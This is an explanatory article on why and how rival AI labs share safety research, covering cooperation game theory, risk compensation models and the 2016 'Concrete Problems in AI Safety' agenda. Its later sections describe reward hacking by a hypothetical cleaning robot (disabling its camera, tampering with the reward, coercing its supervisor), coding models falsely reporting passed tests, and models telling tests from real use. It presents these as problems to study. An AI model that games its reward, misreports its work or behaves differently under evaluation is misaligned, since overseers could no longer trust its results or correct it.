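# Open Sharing of Safety Research Among Competing AI Labs

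## What labs share when they share safety research

AI labs are companies, or parts of companies, that train large neural networks (models) and sell access to them. They compete hard, and most keep the workings of their best models secret, but they have often shared research on making those models safe. Since 2016, several labs have published such research, carried it out jointly with a competitor, or passed findings to rivals in private. Little of this sharing is compulsory. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. It found that most such efforts were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

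### The labs and what they compete for

For most of this period Google had two AI research groups. Google Brain started inside the company, while DeepMind was a British firm, founded in 2010, that Google acquired in 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023). The Next Web described the two as rival camps within Google. But they had the same owner, so their research went to another company only when they shared it with an outside lab such as OpenAI. Google merged the two in April 2023. In a staff message that Google DeepMind (2023) published that day, its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote that building more capable AI safely required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution".

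OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was founded in 2015. Its closest competitor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021 with a group of former OpenAI researchers, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. Anthropic has an unusual legal form. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing required before selling shares to the American public, describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated purpose. Anthropic's is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

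Meta also trains large models and has released the weights of some of them. Weights are the numbers a network learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, alter it and look inside it. Meta announced one such release in October 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*.

China has many more notable labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier, meaning the most capable current models, as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies producing competitive models behind them. The Chinese companies include DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai as an offshoot of Tsinghua University. American labs mostly keep their weights private, while China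 is a major producer of open-weight models.

The best open-weight models are only months behind publicly available proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Raschka notes that the true gap could be wider, since labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

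The labs want much the same things from the market. City AM lists business customers, distribution through the big cloud providers, and investors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) adds chips, data centers and skilled people, which investors' money buys. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg's figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

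### What safety costs

Safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended or to reveal when they do not, while capability research is meant to make them do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. Both draw on the same staff and computers inside a lab, so safety research takes resources from capability research even when nobody objects to it.

Making an AI system safer can take staff time and computing power, delay its release and lower its quality as a product. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described these sacrifices in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A careful company spends more on collecting and sorting data, on testing, on studying the social effects of its product and sometimes on new technical research to make sure the system is reliable. It may lose the advantage of reaching the market first, or turn down a profitable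 product, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil rights.

Safety precautions can make a model perform worse, and this loss of performance is called the alignment tax ("alignment" is the field's word for getting a system to do what people intend). For example, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests may also make it refuse harmless ones. Askell and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff in self-driving cars, where a speed limit makes the car safer but delays the passenger.

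These drawbacks matter more when a rival is close behind. Suppose one lab cuts its testing to release a model a month sooner. Its competitors lose ground unless they cut theirs too, and if they all do, the labs finish in about the same order as they would have otherwise, but with riskier models. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does best by holding back, though all would be better off if all contributed. The argument depends on a real advantage in coming first, but Askell and colleagues grant that latecomers do better in many markets because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

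As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but pacing the development of frontier models is useful only if the whole industry does it.

A company that has found a better precaution can also give it to its competitors. A familiar example is the car seat belt. Diagonal belts of the 1950s had a buckle at rib height, where it could injure the organs behind it. Nils Bohlin, an engineer whom Volvo hired in 1958, designed a belt with one strap across the chest and another across the hips, which the driver could fasten with one hand. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), dates the patent application to 29 August 1958. Volvo then opened the design to every other car maker, though the timing is less certain. Volvo's own history says it did so "immediately", whereas Lemelson-MIT's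 short biography *Nils Bohlin* seems to place the decision around 1963, by which time all new Volvos had belts in the front.

Volvo's seat belt design took a long time to come into wide use after the company shared it. Germany required belts in new cars only from 1974, and according to the DPMA, the share of people wearing them rose from around 60 per cent to over 90 only after the state began fining those who did not, in 1984. Volvo had spared other manufacturers the cost of inventing the belt, but they still had to build it into their cars, and somebody had to persuade drivers to wear it. Similarly, a lab that adopts a rival's safety method avoids having to do the research but still has to find the staff and computing power to apply the result.

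### What changes hands

Volvo had a single design to give away. Safety research takes more forms, and labs have more than research to share:

- A research agenda sets out open problems, often with suggested experiments, for others to take up.
- A method is a way to train, test or inspect a model, in enough detail for another lab to repeat it.
- A negative result is a report that some approach failed, which saves others the expense of trying it.
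- Code and data let another lab run the method without rebuilding it from the paper.
- Model weights let outsiders run experiments on the model itself, including on its internal parts.
- Test access lets another lab put its own questions and tasks to a model, usually without handing over the weights.
- An incident warning tells other labs that a model has misbehaved, or that someone has attacked or misused one, so that they can check their own.

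Labs give up much more by sharing some items on this list than others. An agenda reveals little more to rivals than what a lab is worried about, while weights can be most of the product. Releasing weights openly also doesn't by itself make the release safety research. Meta, for example, presented Muse Spark Open as a model for coding and for agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Safety researchers can study its weights, but competitors can also use them to build products.

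A lab may withhold negative results even though it can't sell them. A rival that knows which approach failed can spend its money on one that might work, and the lab that funded the failed research may prefer that its rivals incur the same expense.

Some safety findings matter to every lab. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so labs could miss dangerous abilities before release. A lab that works out how its own model does this has learned about a weakness that its competitors' tests probably share.

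Labs can share all of this through three channels. One is open publication, in which a lab releases papers, code, data or model weights to everyone, including rivals. The lab cannot choose its readers or recall what it has released. Given the gap that Raschka measured, those readers include developers whose models are about three months behind the best public ones, and who can therefore use a new method almost at once.

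Two labs can also work together directly, either by writing a paper or by holding a joint evaluation, in which each runs its own safety tests on the other's models. Each lab then sees things that the other would not show the public, though they may publish the results afterwards.

Members-only sharing is the exchange of information among a fixed group of firms under agreed terms, as in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large American AI companies set up. It suits material that would do harm if published, such as a warning that explains how someone got past a model's safeguards, which others could use to do the same. But universities, small firms and labs outside the group learn nothing from it, and private discussions between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree to keep up their investment in safety while still competing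 in everything else.

### Where safety research shades into capability research

AI safety research quite often makes a model more commercially valuable as well as safer. Suppose a model that writes software sometimes reports that its program has passed a test the model never ran, and researchers find a training method that stops the false reports. This is clearly safety research, because it corrects misbehavior. It also makes the model a better product, since customers can leave it to work alone for longer and will pay more for it.

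Definitions of safety research are a problem because they depend on what the researchers meant to achieve, and a rival with no interest in safety may still use their paper. A stricter definition would not help much. Askell and colleagues call a system safe if it reliably works as intended, which is what any buyer wants, so they expect safer systems to be worth more on the market. A lab therefore has a commercial motive both to do some kinds of safety research and to keep the results to itself. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a score learned from people's choices between its outputs.

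### From 2016 to 2026

In 2016 researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a joint agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. OpenAI and DeepMind followed in 2017 with a paper on learning from human preferences, which became the basis of later RLHF. From 2020 a team at OpenAI published studies of the inner workings of neural networks in the online journal Distill, and some of its members continued the work at Anthropic after 2021. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic became a listed company, and its outside shareholders may ask what it gains by giving research away.

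Published safety methods may have reduced the work rivals had to do to take precautions, or each lab may still have done most of that work itself. The same papers may also have improved rivals' capabilities, an effect called a capability leak. It is an open question whether labs that shared their work came to trust one another more.

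## Why a lab would help its rivals be safe

A lab that gives a safety method to a competitor loses any advantage it had from being the only one to use it. The lab may still benefit, because a disaster at the competitor could hurt both of them. Some of the harm might be physical, and some would be commercial, since customers and lawmakers may blame other labs as well. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear power industry created and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. OpenAI, in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), uses this case to show that companies have more reason to cooperate when one company's failure damages public trust in all of them.

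A lab also loses less by sharing knowledge than by sharing most of its other assets. It can keep using a training method after explaining it to a rival, whereas it can't use chips that it has lent out. Economists call goods like knowledge non-rival. Writing up the method still takes time, and sharing it gives up any competitive edge it provided. But a lab that expects its rivals to publish can leave the research to them, and if every lab does this, nobody produces the knowledge.

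In 2018, when OpenAI was publishing most of its AI research, it released a statement of principles called the Charter. In it, OpenAI wrote that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future, "while increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". This was more a forecast than a promise, and OpenAI gave no rule for deciding which research counted as safety research.

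A year earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which compared openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to have mostly good short-term effects. The long-term effects were harder to judge, and could depend on whether one wants to benefit people alive now or gives equal weight to future generations. He thought openness about safety measures and about a developer's goals was plausibly good by either standard.

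Bostrom worried more about openness in source code, science and possibly capability, because it could tighten the competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer can spend six months on safety and still finish first if it has a year's lead, but not if it has a month's. Bostrom feared that in a close race, no developer could win if it used a safety method that slowed it down or limited performance. A shared safety method can ease this problem if it shortens the delay that safety work causes.

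### What a cheaper precaution changes

A lab could benefit from making its rival's precautions cheaper. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a precaution cuts the rival's chance of a disaster by 10 percentage points, and the rival would lose 50 in a disaster. The precaution saves the rival 5 on average, so the rival skips it if it costs 8. If the first lab publishes a method that brings the cost down to 4, the rival takes the precaution and is better off by 1.

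Now suppose the same disaster would cost the lab that published the method 30, through lost customers and new regulation. The rival's precaution is then worth 3 to that lab, which gains from sharing as long as sharing costs it less than 3. If everyone else would lose 120, the precaution saves 20 in total and was worth taking even at a cost of 8, but the rival skipped it because it counted only its own loss.

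In this example, sharing a method changes the rival's behavior only if it lowers the precaution's cost from above 5 to below 5. The rival still wouldn't take the precaution if the cost fell from 8 to 6. If the precaution already cost 4, the rival would take it anyway, and a cheaper version would only save it money. Evidence is needed to show how much published methods have lowered real costs.

The calculation also ignores the effect of one lab's choice on the other's. Askell and colleagues include it by treating the decision as a game between two companies, each of which either develops its systems responsibly ("cooperates") or does not ("defects"). A company receives *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the other cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

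*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this inequality that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust** is a high *p*, meaning confidence that the other company will also be careful.
- **Shared upside** is a high *a*, a large benefit when both are careful.
- **Low exposure** means that a company loses little if it is careful alone, so *b* is not much worse than the alternatives. In OpenAI's example, electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a competitor that kept using lead could do them little harm there.
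- **Low advantage** is a low *c*. A company that ignored the standard for USB connectors would gain little, because its product would not fit most devices.
- **Shared downside** is a low *d*, a bad result for everyone when nobody is careful, as after Three Mile Island.

A shared safety method affects several of these at once. Take an invented example in which a company that cooperates gets *a* = 10 if its rival also cooperates and *b* = 0 if it defects, while a company that defects gets *c* = 8 or *d* = 4 in the same two cases. The company should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. If a published method makes precautions cheaper by 1, the payoffs for cooperating rise to 11 and 1, and the company needs less trust in its rival because the required probability falls to one half. But if *c* were 12, defecting would pay more whatever the rival did, and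 a saving of 1 would not change that.

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies to AI companies and others who want more cooperation: correcting mistaken beliefs about the risks and about how far the companies' interests conflict, collaborating on research, opening AI development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high safety standards or penalizing low ones. Joint research may produce solutions that make it less burdensome to develop AI carefully. It also shows companies what their rivals are working on, which could make the rivals' behavior easier to predict. Askell and colleagues suggest projects such as proving mathematically that a system has a given property, agreeing on common tests, and building datasets for safety research.

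In 2019, Askell and colleagues found that active collaboration among AI companies was still fairly limited. Companies had trouble separating research results, data and code from their product plans, and some managers did not want to publish early or at all. Voluntary cooperation also has a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues note that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, a similar program in the American chemical industry. A possible reason is that a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the institute's program and impose sanctions.

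Askell and colleagues apply general game theory to AI companies but do not test it against how those companies behave. Real companies can be more or less careful, may neglect safety without meaning to, and may not know whether a rival has kept its word. The researchers expect cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can then reward a rival's care and retaliate against its neglect. Very fast progress in AI would weaken this effect by making the race more like a game with a single round.

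### How better safety methods can fail to reduce risk

The argument so far assumes that the lab builds the same system whether precautions are cheap or expensive. But the lab might use a better safety method to build something more powerful. This is called risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous.

In a second illustration, a lab chooses how capable to make its system, *k*. Each unit of capability earns it 10. The chance of a disaster is *k*²/*B*, where *B* measures how well the available safety methods work, and a disaster would cost the lab 100. The lab therefore picks *k* to maximize

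10*k* − 100*k*²/*B*

At capability *k*, a small increase earns the lab 10 per unit and adds 200*k*/*B* per unit to the expected loss. The lab stops adding capability where the two are equal, at *k* = *B*/20. If *B* is 10, it chooses a capability of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 2.5 per cent.

Suppose better methods then double *B* to 20. If the lab kept its capability at 0.5, the risk would halve. But the lab now does best by raising its capability to 1, where the risk is 5 per cent. Its expected profit doubles from 2.5 to 5, while outsiders, who share the danger but not the profit, face twice the original risk. If technology limited capability to 0.5, the risk would instead fall to 1.25 per cent.

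The chance of disaster therefore depends on both the quality of safety methods and the most capable system the lab is able to build:

| How well safety methods work (*B*) | No limit on capability | Capability at most 0.75 | Capability at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 3.75% | 3.75% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 2.8% | 1.25% |
| 40 | 10% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

With a limit of 0.75, a modest improvement in safety methods raises the risk because the lab can still expand. Once the lab reaches the limit, further improvements reduce the risk, which falls below its starting level when *B* exceeds 22.5.

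Both worked examples use simple formulas and made-up numbers. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe developed a fuller account, the safety-performance tradeoff model, in which companies also compete with each other. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, describes the model as a curve showing the best performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A company picks a point on the curve by weighing its chance of beating its rivals against the chance of a disaster. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so the same performance carries less risk. Companies respond by moving along the new curve towards higher performance.

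Whether companies trade away the whole safety gain for performance depends on where they start. A company already at the performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive, has no practical way to make that trade, so a better safety method always lowers the risk. A company that has been holding back because of the danger can make the trade, and competition pushes it to do so. For that company, small safety improvements may not lower the risk, and only large ones are sure to help.

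Safety research may therefore do the most good when companies care little about safety, because those companies are likely to be releasing the most powerful systems their chips and staff can produce already. If a lab is delaying a release because of its risks, a new safety method might simply lead it to release sooner.

The model can also produce an increase in total risk, as in the second worked example. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. The increase requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance, as a higher *B* does in the example, and a particular formula for who wins the race. For seat belts and bicycle helmets, risk compensation usually removes only part of the benefit. Competition and a lack of regulation make the problem worse. The model also assumes that safety research doesn't move the performance boundary. If the research also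 helps companies build more capable systems, some risk compensation will occur even among companies at the boundary.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a related conclusion about states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. When competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer weakens a reason to hold back. The resulting risk compensation reduces or reverses the benefit of the safety work.

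The gap between competitors matters as well. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write a lab's safety as

*s* = *A* × *X*^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *X* is the computing power the lab uses for safety, *p* is its system's performance, and *A* and α describe how productive that computing power is. The last term is what they call the safety tax, a close relative of the alignment tax. When θ is high, a better-performing system needs much more computing power to reach the same level of safety. When customers buy only products that are both safe and capable, as they might with self-driving cars, θ can be close to zero or negative.

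Jensen and colleagues then ask what happens when somebody subsidizes one competitor's computing power. If θ is high, helping the weaker competitor catch up makes both cut corners on safety. Shared research could have a similar effect if it improves the performance of a trailing lab's system as well as its safety, because that narrows the gap between the labs. A method that only makes the existing system safer doesn't change the gap.

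None of this gives the size of the effect for AI labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates it for a hypothetical race among three labs. The race runs from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Each lab therefore counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, but gets the whole benefit of better odds of winning the market. In the main scenario, the labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

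Gan then makes safety research 25 per cent more productive at every lab. If the labs kept racing at the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Under these assumptions, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the safety gain across this and two larger improvements, leaving about two thirds or more of it.

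Gan also finds a case for publishing capability research. If every lab published every capability finding at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The labs would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together, and the same period would last 69 months instead of 18. Bostrom's concern doesn't apply to this case, because he was worried about openness that brings competitors closer while they keep racing, and complete, immediate publication would end the race. Gan accepts that real publication falls short of this. Labs keep some research private and release other findings late, which gives them a head start, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

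### Trading knowledge for restraint

A lab could also ask for something in return for sharing its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, analyzes a bargain between two states in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

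In the model, each state decides in every round whether to do research, which may bring a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Eventually one discovery will prove decisive and win the race for the state that made it, but neither state knows when. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, the bargain ends for good and an ordinary race follows.

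The leading lab gains because it is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The trailing lab gets a growing stock of knowledge that the leader has already tested, without paying for the research. Both have fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

The deal enforces itself because each side can punish the other for breaking it. The laggard can threaten to start racing again, and the threat stays credible because sharing keeps the gap from growing. Paying the laggard to stay out can fail because the leader would keep making discoveries, and the gap would widen until the laggard had no hope of catching up. The leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would rejoin the race earlier, and a leader that foresaw that would stop paying earlier still, so neither side would agree to payments in the first place. Stafford and Trager find that payments fail and sharing works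 when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. In other cases, payments work and sharing does not.

A wider gap makes the laggard more willing to deal and the leader less willing. A laggard close behind does not want to give up its good chance of winning, while a leader far ahead expects to win anyway and sees little reason to share. In one of Stafford and Trager's cases, a state that does research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each round, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the decisive one. The laggard refuses the deal if it is one discovery behind, and the leader refuses if it is three or more ahead, so they can agree only when the gap is two discoveries.

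Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, but not so valuable that no deal can hold. It also requires high stakes. When they reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1, the leader had less to fear and refused to share whatever the gap. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind either accepts a deal or gives up without one, so no gap is too large.

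One historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly approved in 1968. The American and Soviet draft only barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those countries objected, and the final treaty also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries have the ability to build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so.

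The treaty is imperfect evidence for the bargain. Some countries could also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge that Dane Swango, who has studied the treaty's origins, rejects the idea that it was such a trade. They also cite research that found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons.

Some of the reasoning about states also applies to AI labs. The knowledge transferred in the model can include ways of operating a technology safely, and a lab that receives a tested method avoids repeating the failures that went into developing it. The size of the lead should matter to labs too, because a leader with a rival a few months behind has more reason to make a deal than one that is several years ahead.

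But a leading lab cannot offer openly published research in exchange for rivals accepting limits, because the bargain depends on its ability to stop sharing. It would have to keep its methods private and share them only with labs that accepted the limits.

Safety research may also be a poor incentive for a rival to drop out. A lab that stops building frontier models has much less use for methods of making them safe, whereas a country without nuclear weapons can still use nuclear power. Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, and their model has only two competitors. If one AI lab dropped out, several others would remain.

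In a passage of its 2018 Charter that Askell and colleagues quote, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project, and it asked for nothing in return. The project had to share OpenAI's values, take safety seriously and come close to building artificial general intelligence (highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. OpenAI left the promise out of the new principles it published in 2026, according to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*.

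### How rivals react to each other

Safety research can show competitors how advanced a lab is. If a lab publishes a study of how its model misbehaves during week-long projects, its rivals learn that the model can work on a project for a week.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how knowledge of rivals' capabilities affects states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. On balance, the risk is lower when everyone's capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in a highly decisive race, where a small lead in performance brings a much larger chance of victory. For AI labs, the danger of revealing capabilities would therefore depend on how much the market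 rewards a slightly better model. A small lead is less decisive when customers can easily switch to a later model.

These models assume that competitors calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize equally.

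Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which took away the prize and everything else they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited. The results did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

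The rival's last move better predicted what a player would do. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs a new test. The pattern is also weaker in the regression they had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, for a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were only about a third higher after a rival's Unsafe move, and the result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

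The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again.

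The experiment did not test sharing, because players had no safety method to give away. They also lacked a lab's main reason for helping a rival, since one player's setback did not harm the other. But if labs respond to each other's conduct as these players seemed to, a method that leads one lab to take a precaution could make its competitors more careful too, even if it doesn't lower their costs.

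## Concrete Problems in AI Safety: a joint research agenda, 2016

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of unsolved problems in AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine learning system could cause unintended harm and suggested experiments for studying each one. It offered few solutions, so rival labs could take mostly questions from it.

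### How the paper came about

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has six authors: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. Christiano did some of his work on the paper at OpenAI.

In an interview that Conn (2016) published in *Transcript* that August, Amodei explained his motives. He had seen speech recognition systems do well on clear recordings of unaccented American speakers and terribly on accents or background noise. When he looked for earlier research on such failures, he found it scattered across fields and often specific to one application. He had also read Bostrom's warnings about machines smarter than humans, but wanted to write about systems that researchers were already building or soon would be.

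The paper was also meant to persuade AI researchers, many of whom did not take safety seriously at the time. In a later conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, who include Amodei and Olah, one of them called it "almost a kind of political project". The plan was to win over skeptics by collecting problems they would accept as reasonable and finding credible authors at several institutions. The same co-founder talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper.

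Both companies praised the collaboration when the paper came out. Olah (2016), writing for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, said the company believed in "rigorous, open, cross-institution work" and wanted to keep collaborating with other groups. Christiano and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that they expected broad safety collaborations to help everyone "build better machine learning systems", and they invited readers to propose more joint papers. Neither company promised to publish anything in particular.

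Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, was interested mainly in the research itself. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper as a guide to the kind of work the organization most wanted to fund. He mentioned the collaboration but made no argument for openness. He also disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy.

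### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behavior that may result from poor design. Most of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. The designer chooses the rule that assigns the reward, called the reward function. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

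Suppose a robot earns a reward only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the reward function doesn't account for the vase. This is a negative side effect. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but could hardly list everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues suggest a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version compares the room with its original state, but this would also give the robot a reason to stop people from changing anything. A better version compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

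Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function, without doing what the designer wanted. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can turn off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes.

Such flaws have several causes. The robot sees only part of the office, so its reward depends on an incomplete view. A designer may reward something that usually goes along with good work, such as the amount of bleach used, and the robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. If a neural network judges the work, the robot may find results that the network rates far too highly. Because a physical device computes the reward, a sufficiently capable agent could tamper with that device. When a person supplies the reward, the agent could have a reason to coerce that person.

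Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as systems grew more complex, because complex systems contain more bugs and give the agent more ways to find them. An agent that has found an easy source of reward has no incentive to stop using it. They argued that researchers should study the problem in general instead of blaming each designer for a bad reward function, because the same causes appear in many different systems.

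"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes, as one remedy, making the reward function an agent too. Ordinarily the cleaning agent can search for weaknesses in a reward function that never responds. A second agent could instead look for cases that the cleaning agent presents as successes but a person would mark as failures, such as the robot with its eyes closed. The checking agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the one it checks. Capping the total reward is simpler but wouldn't help here, because the robot could still reach the cap with its eyes closed.

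In scalable oversight, the designer knows what a good result is but can't check for it often enough. A user could judge the robot's cleaning accurately by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that after every training attempt. Training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then learn to satisfy the signal at the expense of the real goal, so a lack of oversight makes side effects and reward hacking worse.

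Amodei and colleagues propose training the agent with rewards for only a small fraction of its attempts, while still judging it on all of them. An agent that ignored the ungraded attempts would learn very slowly. A better one uses the graded attempts to learn what predicts a good grade. It might find that a user who answers yes to "is the room clean?" usually gives a high grade after a detailed inspection, and later that the absence of visible dirt usually predicts a yes. It can then learn from many quick checks and a few detailed inspections. Hiding dirt under a rug would make the quick checks less reliable predictors, so the agent has a reason to avoid it.

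"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first suggests a small experiment in which an agent learns to balance a pole but sees its reward in only a random 10 per cent of attempts. The researcher measures whether it learns nearly as fast as an agent that always sees its reward. The next experiment would use Atari games and let the agent choose which moments to have scored. Amodei and colleagues note that a good way to learn from limited reward feedback would probably be useful for reinforcement learning even apart from safety. OpenAI and DeepMind worked on the same problem in their 2017 paper on human preferences.

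Safe exploration concerns the harm an agent can do while it is learning. A cleaning robot has to experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. One remedy is to let an agent experiment freely only where its worst mistake is recoverable. For example, a small drone high above the ground can try maneuvers because a person or another program has time to rescue it.

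The fifth problem, distributional shift, arises when a system meets conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet. Machine learning systems are often as confident in unfamiliar situations as in familiar ones, so they give no warning that they may be wrong.

One remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. If *p*₀(*x*) is how often a situation *x* occurred in training and *p*\*(*x*) is how often it occurs in use, each example gets the weight

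*p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)

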